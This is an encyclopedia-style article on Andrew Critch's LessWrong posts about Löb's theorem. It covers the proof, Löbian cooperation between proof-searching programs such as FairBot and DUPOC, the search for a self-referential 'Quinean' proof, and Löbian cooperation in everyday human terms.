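# Andrew Critch's LessWrong posts on Löb's theorem and cooperation, 2022–2023

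## Löb's theorem and programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic that concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Martin Löb, a German mathematician, published it in 1955. Researchers have since used it in game theory to explain how two programs that can read each other's source code may cooperate where the usual theory predicts that both will refuse.

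Between November 2022 and March 2023, Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works part-time at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, published a series of posts about the theorem on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He wanted a proof that people would find intuitive, and he argued that people sometimes cooperate in the same way as the programs. In the earliest post, *Open technical problem* (2022), he put the theorem into everyday words: if reasoners believe that believing a prophecy would make it come true, they will believe the prophecy. He cared about the theorem because it lets agents predict each other without endlessly simulating each other's thoughts.

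### The theorem and its notation

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ⊢ p means that PA can prove the sentence p. The symbol ⊢ is not part of PA. It belongs to people who discuss PA from outside. But Kurt Gödel showed how to code formulas and whole proofs as numbers, much as a computer stores text as a string of bits, and this turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. The sentence □p, which one reads as "p is provable", is a claim of this kind: some number codes a PA proof of p. PA can use □p as a line in its own proofs. Löb's theorem is then short:

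> If ⊢ □p→p, then ⊢ p.

In words, if PA can prove the conditional "if p is provable, then p", PA can prove p outright.

As the philosopher Graham Priest explained in *Inference* (2021), PA can prove □p→p only if it can prove p itself. The theorem surprises people because the conditional seems modest enough for PA to prove in every case. Anyone who trusts PA's axioms thinks that whatever PA proves is true, and so accepts □p→p for every p, including false ones. For a false p, the conditional just means that PA has no proof of p.

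If p is the statement 1=0, then □p→p means that PA does not prove 1=0, i.e. that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 1=0. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb was answering a question from the American logician Leon Henkin. Gödel's methods yield a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability (⊢ H↔□H), and Henkin asked whether PA can prove H. It can, although it is hard to see where a proof would start. Half of the equivalence is ⊢ □H→H, so ⊢ H by Löb's theorem.

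The proof of the theorem needs three rules for □:

- *Necessitation*: from ⊢ p, conclude ⊢ □p. Given a proof of p, PA can check it step by step and confirm that it exists.
- *Distributivity*: ⊢ □(p→q)→(□p→□q). A proof of p→q and a proof of p together make a proof of q.
- *Internal necessitation*: ⊢ □p→□□p. This is necessitation again, as a theorem inside PA.

This notation confused some readers of Critch's *Löb's Lemma* (24 December 2022), which arranges the proof as below. One had read the last rule, internal necessitation, as "(⊢ □p)→□□p" and wondered why it wasn't just a special case of necessitation. The ⊢ applies to the whole line. Necessitation starts from an actual proof of p, whereas internal necessitation is a conditional that PA can prove whether or not p has a proof.

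Another reader asked why one could not drop the extra symbols by writing → for "conclude" and □ for ⊢. Critch replied with the example □(1=0)→(2=3). If PA is consistent, □(1=0) is false, which makes the conditional true, but PA cannot prove it. Because PA can refute 2=3, a proof of the conditional would give a proof that □(1=0) is false, and so a proof of PA's own consistency. Some truths about provability are therefore not provable in PA, and using a single symbol would blur the difference.

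### The proof

The usual proof uses a sentence, Ψ (psi), that means "if this sentence is provable, then p", which is written formally as ⊢ Ψ↔(□Ψ→p). The diagonal lemma, a general result about self-reference in arithmetic, guarantees that such a sentence exists for every p. Critch arranges the proof to separate the steps that concern only Ψ from those that use the assumption □p→p.

**Löb's Lemma.** If ⊢ Ψ↔(□Ψ→p), then ⊢ □Ψ↔□p.

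In the lines below, "□Ψ ⊢ q" means that PA can prove q if it may also assume □Ψ.

- (L1) □Ψ ⊢ □□Ψ, by internal necessitation.
- (L2) □Ψ ⊢ □(□Ψ→p), from the definition of Ψ by necessitation and distributivity.
- (L3) □Ψ ⊢ □p, from L1 and L2 by distributivity.
- (L4) ⊢ □Ψ→□p, from L3 by the deduction theorem.

For the other direction:

- (L5) ⊢ p→(□Ψ→p), a tautology.
- (L6) ⊢ □p→□(□Ψ→p), from L5 by necessitation and distributivity.
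- (L7) ⊢ □(□Ψ→p)→□Ψ, from the definition of Ψ by necessitation and distributivity.
- (L8) ⊢ □p→□Ψ, from L6 and L7.

According to Critch, Ψ has very little content apart from the p at its end, so it makes sense that proving Ψ is equivalent to proving p. Löb's theorem needs only L4.

**Löb's theorem.** If ⊢ □p→p, then ⊢ p.

- (T1) ⊢ □Ψ→□p, by L4.
- (T2) ⊢ □p→p, by assumption.
- (T3) ⊢ □Ψ→p, from T1 and T2.
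- (T4) ⊢ Ψ, from T3, because Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ→p.
- (T5) ⊢ □Ψ, from T4 by necessitation.
- (T6) ⊢ p, from T3 and T5.

The trick is in the last three lines. T3 is the content of Ψ, so PA has proved Ψ. PA can then prove that Ψ is provable, and by T3 this implies p.

A reader objected to line L4, which uses the deduction theorem, the rule that if PA with an extra assumption X can prove q, then PA alone can prove X→q. The reader pointed out that this rule fails in standard modal logics (logics with an operator like □), since one could assume p, get □p by necessitation, and conclude p→□p, which is not a theorem. Critch agreed that the two rules cannot be combined freely. Necessitation applies only to what PA proves without X, because □ still means "provable in PA" and not "provable in PA plus X". For example, if X is the statement that PA is consistent, PA plus X proves X but does not prove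 that PA alone can prove X. Lines L1 to L3 are safe because they apply necessitation only to the definition of Ψ, which PA proves without any assumption.

Another reader showed that the proof can also avoid the deduction theorem altogether. The definition of Ψ gives ⊢ □Ψ→□(□Ψ→p), and distributivity turns this into ⊢ □Ψ→(□□Ψ→□p). Combining this with internal necessitation, ⊢ □Ψ→□□Ψ, gives L4. Critch agreed but kept his version, which he finds more intuitive and which needs fewer parentheses.

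A sentence closely related to Ψ produces a paradox. In 1942 the American logician Haskell Curry published an argument about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then p". Ordinary reasoning about truth leads from that sentence to p in a few lines, whatever p is. Priest uses the example "Julius Caesar was a frog", and shows that the steps match those of Löb's proof. Löb's proof avoids the paradox because provability is weaker than truth. From □Ψ the proof derives only □p, at L4, and it can move from □p to p only where PA can prove □p → p. The assumption at T2 grants that step for a single sentence.

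One commenter on *Löb's Lemma* thought the two-part arrangement hid the computational side of the theorem. If one treats the assumption □p→p as a function f that takes a proof of p's provability and returns p, Löb's theorem constructs a fixed point of f. The construction is essentially the Y combinator, which lets a function call itself in a language without built-in recursion.

### Programs that read each other's code

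In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, and independently, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, used these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects instead of cooperating raises their own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 2, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

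Open-source game theory keeps the same payoffs, but each player is a program that receives the other's source code before it moves. The real contest is between the people who choose which program to submit. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither designer could do better by submitting a different one. His example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each. If one designer submits any other program, the remaining copy defects and that designer earns at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

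Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical code is fragile. Critch observed that both programs defect if one has a stray comment in its code, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A designer could add a list of approved opponents, but would then have to do all the reasoning in advance. Running the opponent's code to see what it does seems more natural, but if both programs do this, they simulate each other without end. Later researchers fixed this by giving each program a small probability of acting without simulating, so that the chain of simulations stops.

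Barasz and colleagues took a different approach. Their program FairBot cooperates if and only if PA can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is much less obvious, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with FairBot's definition.

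Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". It follows from the two programs' code that ⊢ □A→B and ⊢ □B→A. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half, so ⊢ □(A and B)→(A and B). This is the assumption of Löb's theorem with "A and B" as p, so PA proves "A and B", and both FairBots cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on comparing the two source codes, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. Later writers call this Löbian cooperation. Because a proof of cooperation is enough to cause it, the proof exists. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when it could have defected and earned 3. Barasz and colleagues designed a more selective program, PrudentBot, to fix that. A bigger problem in running FairBot is that it searches through proofs of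 every length, so if no proof exists, the search never ends.

### DUPOC against itself

Critch's 2016 preprint put a limit on the length of the proofs, and the journal version was published as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell called the bounded program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC(k) searches all strings of up to k characters, in alphabetical order, for a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with DUPOC(k). It always halts, returning C if it finds a proof and D otherwise. Against a program that cooperates unconditionally, DUPOC(k) cooperates if k is large enough to fit a proof that the program cooperates. It defects if k is 10, because no such proof fits into ten characters.

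When DUPOC(k) plays against a copy of itself, it returns C only if it first finds a proof that DUPOC(k) returns C. Neither copy can cooperate without such a proof, so it is not obvious how either could come to cooperate.

Critch and colleagues describe how people usually try to resolve the circularity. Some look for a reduction to smaller values of k, as one would in a repeated game, but the game is played only once and DUPOC(k) does not refer to versions of itself with smaller k. Others suspect that both answers are possible, which cannot be right for a deterministic program that halts. Most reason that DUPOC(k) would have to prove that DUPOC(k) proves that DUPOC(k) proves, and so on, which no finite text could contain. On any of these views, the search finds no proof and the program defects.

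At several talks, a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty had around five minutes to discuss the question in small groups, and about 95% predicted defection. In 2016, Critch had reported that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question got it wrong at first. These are speakers' informal tallies, but they leave little doubt that the right answer is hard to see.

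For large k, the two programs cooperate. The reason is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Write □ₙp for "p has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Let f be an increasing, computable function that, for all large k, exceeds some constant multiple of the logarithm of k. Suppose that for some k₁,

> ⊢ for all k > k₁, □ₙp(k)→p(k), where n = f(k).

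Then for some k₂,

> ⊢ for all k > k₂, p(k).

The theorem also assumes a reasonably efficient proof system, usually some extension of PA. The system must allow abbreviations and express the number k in about log k characters, and a formal check of a proof must be at most a constant factor longer than the proof.

For DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)", and set f(k) = k and k₁ = 0. The condition is then that if there is a proof of at most k characters that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy, DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy. This holds because DUPOC(k) would find the proof and act on it. So cooperation is provable for every k above some k₂. One fixed proof covers all these k, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the number k itself, which takes about log k characters to write. For large k, the complete proof is therefore far shorter than the k-character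 limit, and DUPOC(k) finds it.

Critch and colleagues retell the proof in words for two DUPOCs, and their outline follows the numbered lines above. Ψ is now "if this sentence is verified, the agents will cooperate". If the agents can verify Ψ, they can verify that they will cooperate (L4). Verified cooperation makes them cooperate (T2), so Ψ is true (T4). This reasoning is itself a verification of Ψ (T5), so they cooperate (T6). Because Ψ refers to itself, the argument avoids an infinite regress of proofs about proofs, and no line nests □ more than two deep.

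Critch calls a program "fair", roughly, if it cooperates whenever there is a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate. He proved that any two fair programs cooperate once their limits are large enough, even if they are not copies of each other. Critch and colleagues also considered a probabilistic DUPOC, which looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least one half, the probability that two of these both cooperate is at least 2q−1.

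The same theorem can also produce defection. CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so it never exploits anyone. Yet two CUPODs defect against each other, because the argument above still holds with C and D exchanged. A short proof of mutual defection would cause mutual defection, so for large k such a proof exists. Many readers expected CUPOD to cooperate with a copy of itself more easily than DUPOC, which defects by default. But when either program plays its copy, the outcome depends mainly on which move a proof can trigger, not on the default move.

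There is no such self-fulfilling statement when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They had considered arguing from symmetry that mirror-image programs should make opposite moves, but could not rely on this because swapping C and D in the two programs leaves the proof checker unchanged. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) made the argument work by building a proof system in which the swap turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must then make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, which means both programs' proof searches fail. Duclaux and colleagues also re-derived DUPOC's cooperation with itself and formalized their results in Lean, a language in which a computer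 checks each step of a proof.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how large k has to be as an open problem and suggests starting with a table of the smallest k at which two explicitly written programs cooperate. Running time is a separate obstacle, since an alphabetical search takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the search order. If both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second.

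Critch and colleagues were less satisfied with the sentence Ψ. They admitted that its meaning is abstract and hard to connect with anything the agents do. The first open problem in their paper is to find a proof that refers to itself as a whole and doesn't need a sentence like Ψ. Critch posted about that problem on LessWrong in November 2022. A little over two months later, he posted a proof of cooperation that uses a lemma by James Payor instead of Löb's theorem.

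## November 2022: the search for a proof that refers to itself

Critch posted *Open technical problem* on 24 November 2022. He thought real agents sometimes already reason in a Löbian way, and he wanted more people to understand how. When a reader suggested a well-known plain-language account of Gödel's theorem as a model, Critch answered that it explains the theorem's statement but not its proof.

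Löb's theorem already had illustrations of that sort. Critch and colleagues mention one by the logician Raymond Smullyan, about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used the theorem to argue that the cure is bound to work. Critch wanted a proof that people would accept as easily as the story.

### The Cartoon Guide and its strange sentence

The best attempt Critch knew of was the 2008 *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and Marcello Herreshoff. It shows PA as a smiling face and the sentence Ψ as a box to unpack, and its proof takes ten steps. Critch still found it quite confusing, and he blamed Ψ, which means "if this sentence is provable, then p". Working with Ψ takes a lot of fiddling with implications inside other implications.

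PA has no word for "this sentence". As Yudkowsky explains, Ψ instead contains a recipe that produces a complete copy of Ψ, including the recipe. A quine, a program that prints its own full text, works in the same way. Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein (2016), in *Löb's Theorem*, give this example in the programming language Python:

```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The first line stores a template with a gap, marked %s. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is the whole program. Replacing the instruction to print the text with the statement "if this text is provable, then p" gives Ψ.

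Critch proposed to apply the trick to a whole proof instead of a sentence. Open Problem 1 in his 2022 paper with Dennis and Russell gives this template:

1. This proof is a proof of p.
2. Therefore □p.
3. By assumption, □p→p.
4. Therefore p, by lines 2 and 3.

Critch suspected that the diagonal lemma, which supplies self-referential sentences, could also supply self-referential proofs. He called such a proof a Quinean proof. If the approach worked, a cartoon guide would need only four panels. He guessed that the work would take three months, as long as his earlier paper on proofs of limited length had taken.

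Two days later he added a reason for preferring this kind of self-reference. Documents often refer to themselves, but sentences rarely do. His own post contained a sentence that began "The aim of this post is", and he pointed out that readers would not have found it odd. He wasn't sure why. Perhaps people only tolerate a text that refers to itself once it has enough other content.

He also warned against dismissing the template on the grounds that no proof can refer to itself. He wrote that Löb's theorem can be used to construct self-referential proofs, but did not show how. Henkin's sentence H, which PA proves by Löb's theorem, illustrates the possibility. H amounts to the claim that H has a shortest proof, so the shortest proof of H proves that such a proof exists, and is itself that proof. But this example relies on Löb's theorem, and Critch was asking for a self-referential proof of the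 theorem that does not use Ψ.

### The cooperative affidavit

Critch and colleagues had a practical use in mind. Suppose that institutions A and B each have policies, staff and a culture that will make them cooperate once they know that the other will. They are DUPOC-like, in other words. Representatives of each inspect the other and attach their findings to a signed document, which the paper calls a cooperative affidavit. It argues roughly as follows:

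1. This document and the attached records are a self-fulfilling prediction that A and B will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read them, and can therefore tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policies are such that it will cooperate on concluding that the other will.
4. Therefore A and B will cooperate.

The affidavit only triggers policies that the institutions already have. It is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement. Most of the work is adopting the policies and inspecting thoroughly enough that both sides know about them.

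Openness can also end cooperation between two institutions that cooperate mainly because they understand each other poorly. If each is ready to defect once it becomes confident that the other will, they resemble CUPODs, and becoming transparent to each other can make a prediction of defection self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to consider becoming more DUPOC-like before they reveal their inner workings. They thought a solution to Open Problem 1 might show how.

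The affidavit's weak point is line 1. Two institutions with no such policies could sign a document with the same line, and it would be false. The inspection records distinguish this affidavit from that one because they are the evidence for line 3, which anyone who doubts line 1 has to check first.

### Where the assumption enters

Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty about the template. Lines 1 and 2 do not mention the assumption □p→p. If they were valid without it, they would show that every sentence is provable, including 1=0.

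Critch replied that line 1 should contain a compressed copy of line 3, much as the string in a quine is a compressed copy of the program. He admitted someone might complain that the cartoon makes the compression look like magic. But the Cartoon Guide had not spelled out its self-reference in pictures either; it explained Ψ in ordinary language, next to a drawing of a sentence unpacking itself.

Another reader, whom Critch addressed as Alex, explained that line 1 is a claim that needs checking, and that the check fails unless the text really ends in a proof of p. He then gave a version that is certainly valid. In it, line 1 becomes "n codes a proof of p", where n is the number that codes the usual proof of p from □p→p. The other three lines follow and give a second proof of p. Yudkowsky objected that readers would have to work through the usual proof before they could follow the simplified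 one. Critch agreed that this would be cheating, since the usual proof still contains Ψ.

One commenter thought that line 2 does not follow from line 1. □p means that PA alone can prove p, but the template also assumes □p→p, so one could conclude at line 2 only that PA can prove (□p→p)→p. The objection would be right if □p→p were an extra axiom. But Löb's theorem supposes that PA has already proved □p→p, so a complete version of the template could include that proof and would need no extra axiom.

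The distinction is easy to miss, and Yudkowsky had set a puzzle about it in his 2008 post *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. He pretended that the theorem yields (□p→p)→p for every p. It would then follow by ordinary logic that every unprovable sentence is true, including 2=1. The mistake is to apply the deduction theorem to a proof that uses necessitation, as the cartoon proof does in step 8.

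A further comment came closer to what Critch wanted. Let q be the version of Löb's theorem that PA can state about itself, □(□p→p)→□p. Its author showed that q follows from □q:

- Assume □q and □(□p→p).
- By internal necessitation, □□(□p→p).
- By □q and distributivity, □□p.
- By distributivity, □(□p→p) gives □□p→□p, and therefore □p.

So PA proves □q→q, meaning that if Löb's theorem is provable, it is true. The argument doesn't mention Ψ, but it needs Löb's theorem to get from □q→q to q. Someone who already has the theorem as a rule about PA can use the argument to prove it inside PA, but the argument can't establish the rule itself.

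### Löb's theorem as a Y combinator

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote the longest reply. He argued that Löb's theorem is the Y combinator with a layer of quotation added, and that Critch was therefore unlikely to find a simpler proof.

The factorial function shows how the Y combinator replaces built-in recursion. One would normally define the factorial by saying that the factorial of 0 is 1, and that the factorial of any other n is n times the factorial of n−1. To avoid mentioning the factorial in its own definition, let f be an operation that takes any function r and returns a new function:

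> f(r) = the function that sends 0 to 1, and any other n to n × r(n−1)

The factorial is the function that f leaves unchanged. To find it, define g(s) = f(s(s)), and then apply g to itself:

> g(g) = f(g(g))

So g(g) is the factorial. For n = 2 it gives 2 × g(g)(1), which is 2 × 1 × g(g)(0), or 2. The expression g(g) is finite and unfolds only as far as the calculation needs, whereas writing the factorial as f(f(f(…))) would never end.

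In the logical version, f is the assumption □p→p, which turns a quoted proof of p into p. The definition becomes g(s) = f(s("s")), where "s" is a quotation of s. The proof of p is g("g").

This also explains where Ψ comes from. The variable s has to stand for something that yields p when given a quotation of itself, so it must be a proof of Ψ, the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then p". In the numbered proof given earlier, g is the proof of □Ψ→p at line T3. It is also a proof of Ψ (T4), and it is quoted at T5 and applied to that quotation at T6.

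The comparison had been made before. *Löb's theorem is almost Y combinator* (2016) writes the proof as a program and notes that erasing every □ leaves exactly Curry's Y combinator. *How can basic arithmetic make a self-referential sentence?* traces quines and self-referential formulas to the same technique.

Soares used the comparison to show why the template fails. If line 1 checks every line of its own proof, the check needs at least one step for each line. Three more lines follow it, so a proof of n lines would need at least n+3 lines. Only an infinite proof could satisfy this, and infinite proofs would let one derive contradictions. The same problem arises with f(f(f(…))).

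A finite version has to be less direct. Line 1 can cite a different proof of p, just as g(g) and f(g(g)) are different expressions with the same value, but then one needs to know that such a proof exists. According to Soares, the principle that one may assume a quoted proof of p while proving p is Löb's theorem itself. He joked that the theorem has a very direct and intuitive proof once you have already proved it.

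Critch accepted that his proof would need much of the same machinery, plus some more to check itself. He expected sceptics to say that it was harder and less efficient than the usual proof, and expected to agree. He still thought it would be valuable, because people such as lawyers are used to documents that refer to themselves, e.g. bylaws. (Ben Pace noted that sentences with "hereby" also refer to themselves.) Critch was willing to work with those people's intuitions, even if they were wrong about the Y combinator.

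Soares answered that the usual proof already refers to itself, because if one expands g("g") far enough, a quotation of the whole proof appears inside it. He asked Critch to describe the self-reference he wanted in the simpler setting of functions, where there is no quotation to keep track of. In that setting, a solution to the open problem would have to provide a new alternative to the Y combinator. Critch put off the discussion until he had spent more time looking for a positive result.

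Soares was right about the literal template. Line 1 can't be a line-by-line check, and without such a check it assumes what the proof is supposed to show. His argument is weaker against a longer proof that hides the machinery well, because logic alone can't settle whether lawyers would find that proof easier.

But it is hard to say what would count as success. Line 1 of any such proof is a sentence about a text that contains line 1, so the proof would still include a sentence that refers to itself indirectly. Critch objected only to sentences that refer to themselves "narrowly and directly", and he never gave a formal test for that. One reader who shared Soares's doubts suggested building the diagonal lemma into the way formulas are coded as numbers. The self-referential proof might then be simple to write down, and its audience wouldn't need to know about anything strange in the coding.

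### The machine-checked proof

Another reader thought that Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein had already solved the problem. Their paper formalizes Löb's theorem in three ways in Agda, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The first adds the theorem to a very small language as a basic rule and shows, in 12 lines of code, that the rule is safe to add. The second proves the theorem in about a hundred lines but assumes that quines exist. The third assumes only that the language can put an expression inside quotation marks, and builds the quine from that.

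Critch replied that the paper still uses Ψ. Gross and colleagues use a quine to build that sentence, but Critch wanted a quine that builds a proof. His reply seems correct. The second version also supports Soares's point that the proof becomes short once one can assume self-reference. The paper compares it to a Python program that prints its own text by opening the file it is stored in instead of constructing the text. In an earlier project, *lob*, Gross had formalized the theorem from the Cartoon Guide and started a version based on a quine.

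### Proofs since 2022

No one appears to have published a proof that meets Critch's condition. His next attempt, *Löb's Lemma*, came a month later and still used Ψ. *A proof of inner Löb's theorem*, another short post, also starts by building a self-referential sentence, and its author admits to glossing over the details of how this works. Payor's lemma, which Critch took up in early 2023, avoids Ψ but is a different theorem.

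In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) also looked for an easier proof, in their case one that is less tedious to check by computer. They assumed as an axiom that every function is computable, a shortcut that had worked for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. This gave them a formula that PA can prove of exactly the sentences it proves, and it let them get self-reference, through the diagonal lemma, with little effort. It did not give them Löb's theorem, because PA must also prove general facts about that formula, such as distributivity and internal necessitation. The tedious part is showing that □ obeys its rules, which the usual proof, the Cartoon Guide and Critch's template all assume.

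In 2023 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted a proof of Löb's theorem based on computability theory. One proof of this general type starts by assuming ⊢ □p→p and defining PA* as PA with "not p" as an extra axiom. PA* proves that p is not provable in PA, which is the same as proving that PA* is consistent.

Let Z be a program that takes the code of any program and searches for a PA* proof that this program never halts when run on its own code. Z halts if it finds one. If Z halts on its own code, PA* has proved that it doesn't. But PA* can also verify any run that halts, so PA* would be inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in PA*, and PA* proves its own consistency, so it proves that Z never halts on its own code. Z will find this proof and halt. PA* is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves p.

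A proof like this doesn't use Ψ, and programmers may well find it easier. But it doesn't refer to itself, so it isn't Quinean. It also relies on the statement "Z never halts on its own code", which is true exactly when PA* cannot prove it. This is the kind of narrow self-reference that Critch wanted to avoid, written as a program.

Work on circular proofs comes closer to his template. In 2014 the logician Daniyar Shamkanov published a proof system for provability logic, the logic of □, in which a proof may loop back to its own goal. Suppose the goal is to derive □p from □(□p→p). By the rules for □, it is enough to derive p from □p→p and □(□p→p). This requires □p, and deriving □p from □(□p→p) was the original goal, so the proof points back to its start and stops there. Such a loop would ordinarily prove nothing, but it is valid in Shamkanov's system because every trip around it passes through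 a step that introduces a □.

Neither Critch nor his readers mentioned this work, and no later source seems to connect it with the open problem. It would not solve the problem as Critch posed it, because when □ means "provable in PA", one needs Löb's theorem to show that such loops are safe. But it is a short proof that appeals to itself as a whole, contains no Ψ, and would fit into a cartoon.

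## January 2023: Löb's argument in ordinary language and in feelings

In January 2023, Critch published two posts that keep the usual proof of Löb's theorem, including the sentence Ψ, but change the meaning of □. In the first, □p means that p is implicit in what someone knows. In the second, it means that a feeling "checks out". If the argument still holds with these meanings, people who know no logic may still cooperate in a Löbian way.

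### The party invitation

*Löbian party invitations*, posted on 1 January, grew out of the discussion of the open problem. Critch said about a quarter of his inspiration came from Ben Pace's remark about "hereby". "You are hereby invited" means that this sentence is itself the invitation, so invitations seemed a natural place to look for self-reference.

Critch calls a statement implicit if it follows by deduction from things you know. Explicit knowledge counts too, since every statement implies itself. Let p be "you're invited to the party", and suppose the host sends only this message:

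> If you're implicitly invited to the party, then you're invited.

This is □p→p, the assumption of Löb's theorem. The guest considers Ψ, "if this sentence is implicit, then you're invited", and follows the numbered proof. If Ψ is implicit, the guest is implicitly invited (T1) and therefore, by the host's message, invited (T3). This conditional is Ψ itself, so Ψ is true (T4). The guest worked this out from things they know, so Ψ is implicit (T5), and they are invited (T6).

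One reader doubted that "logically derivable" is a reasonable definition of "implicit", and thought the proof depended on this definition. The reader added that people without training might take even "logically derivable" to mean something else.

The definition causes a further problem because what people know is true, and so is whatever follows from it. An implicit invitation would then always be an invitation, and the guest could accept □p→p without hearing from the host. The same argument would show that the guest is invited to every party and that the moon is made of cheese. PA avoids this because it cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. The guest would need a similar restriction, which is an odd requirement for reading an invitation. A letter to Inference about Priest's essay discusses the same problem with the everyday word "provable", since people take everything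 provable to be true and Gödel seems to rely on this in his own theorem.

The host's message is also a stronger claim than it looks. "If you implicitly owe me a thousand dollars, then you owe me a thousand dollars" has the same form, and anyone who saw what it implied would reject it. As the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) pointed out, people should sometimes give up a premise rather than accept what follows from it. The invitation is more persuasive because hosts decide who is invited and can make the message true.

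Critch later clarified that arguments in natural language are almost never theorems, because people aren't perfectly rational. Someone can accept every premise of the party argument and remain unconvinced.

### Two kinds of Löbian cooperation

After his 2019 paper, a couple of dozen people asked Critch whether Löb's theorem describes how humans naturally cooperate. He answered "probably sometimes" and explained this on 17 January in *Löbian emotional processing of emergent cooperation*. He called the post an opinion based on mathematics, reflection and speculation, not on systematic psychological studies.

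Cooperation is *functionally Löbian* if people notice that they expect cooperation from each other, and this expectation causes them to cooperate. This matches the theorem's assumption, □p→p, and its conclusion, p. *Procedurally Löbian* cooperation is the special case in which the mental steps in between also resemble the proof.

The functional kind is much weaker than the theorem. Two FairBots start with no reason to expect cooperation, and Löb's theorem supplies the proof. The people in Critch's story already expect cooperation at the start, so p follows from □p and □p→p in one step, without Löb's theorem. Only the procedural kind could explain where that expectation comes from.

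Critch also gives a looser description, in which you feel that someone will probably be nice to you, so you are nice to them now. This covers kindness towards someone who is nice to everybody, where your expectation is correct but not self-fulfilling, because their behaviour doesn't depend on it.

### The proof as a series of feelings

To illustrate the procedural kind, Critch imagines hanging out with a group and wondering whether they will do something cooperative together. He treats feelings as claims about the world, so the feeling that pigs can probably fly is false if pigs can't fly. Here p is the feeling "we're all going to do the cooperative thing together". For any feeling X, □X is the feeling that X checks out. He leaves open how people check their feelings, which he thinks may vary from person to person.

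As the group starts to seem wholesome, he has a feeling Ψ: "if this feeling checks out, then we're all going to do the cooperative thing". It seems humble to him, because it is only a hypothesis about its own validity. He doesn't believe Ψ yet, but he is confident that he knows what it means. This confidence corresponds to the definition ⊢ Ψ↔(□Ψ→p). The remaining steps go as follows:

| What Critch feels | In symbols | Line of the proof |
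|---|---|---|
| There isn't much to Ψ apart from the expectation of cooperation, so if Ψ checks out, that expectation does too. | □Ψ→□p | L4, reused as T1 |
| If it checks out that we'll cooperate, I'll feel part of a team and want to do my part. The others here work the same way. | □p→p | T2 |
| I'm getting optimistic. Ψ was tentative before, but now it feels true. | □Ψ→p, which is Ψ | T3 and T4 |
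| Ψ really does check out now, so we're going to cooperate. | □Ψ, and then p | T5 and T6 |

Critch says he has often had experiences that fit this description with friends and family, many of whom are not very mathematical. He estimates that his own intuitive processing of cooperation in groups is functionally Löbian about 40% of the time and procedurally Löbian about 10% of the time. He doesn't know the figures for other people, but suspects they may be higher, since he considers himself somewhat disagreeable by nature.

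He estimated these percentages by introspection alone, without recording and classifying occasions. The functional kind is defined more loosely, so the 40% would be easy to reach.

### Cooperation that Critch excludes

Critch gives three examples of cooperation that is not Löbian.

- *Altruism.* Alice gives Bob food because he is hungry. Bob later finds her wallet and returns it. Alice expected nothing from Bob when she helped him.
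- *Duty.* Alice and Bob inspect farms together, and Alice picks Bob up each morning because it's her job. She does so when he is cranky, and might continue even if she learned that he was under investigation for embezzlement.
- *Tit-for-tat.* In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The player responds to past cooperation and needs no expectation about the present round.

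In the second example, Alice might refuse to pick Bob up because she expected him to do something terrible in the car. Critch considers this close to Löbian defection, but it doesn't quite fit because Bob never gets into the car, so her prediction doesn't come true.

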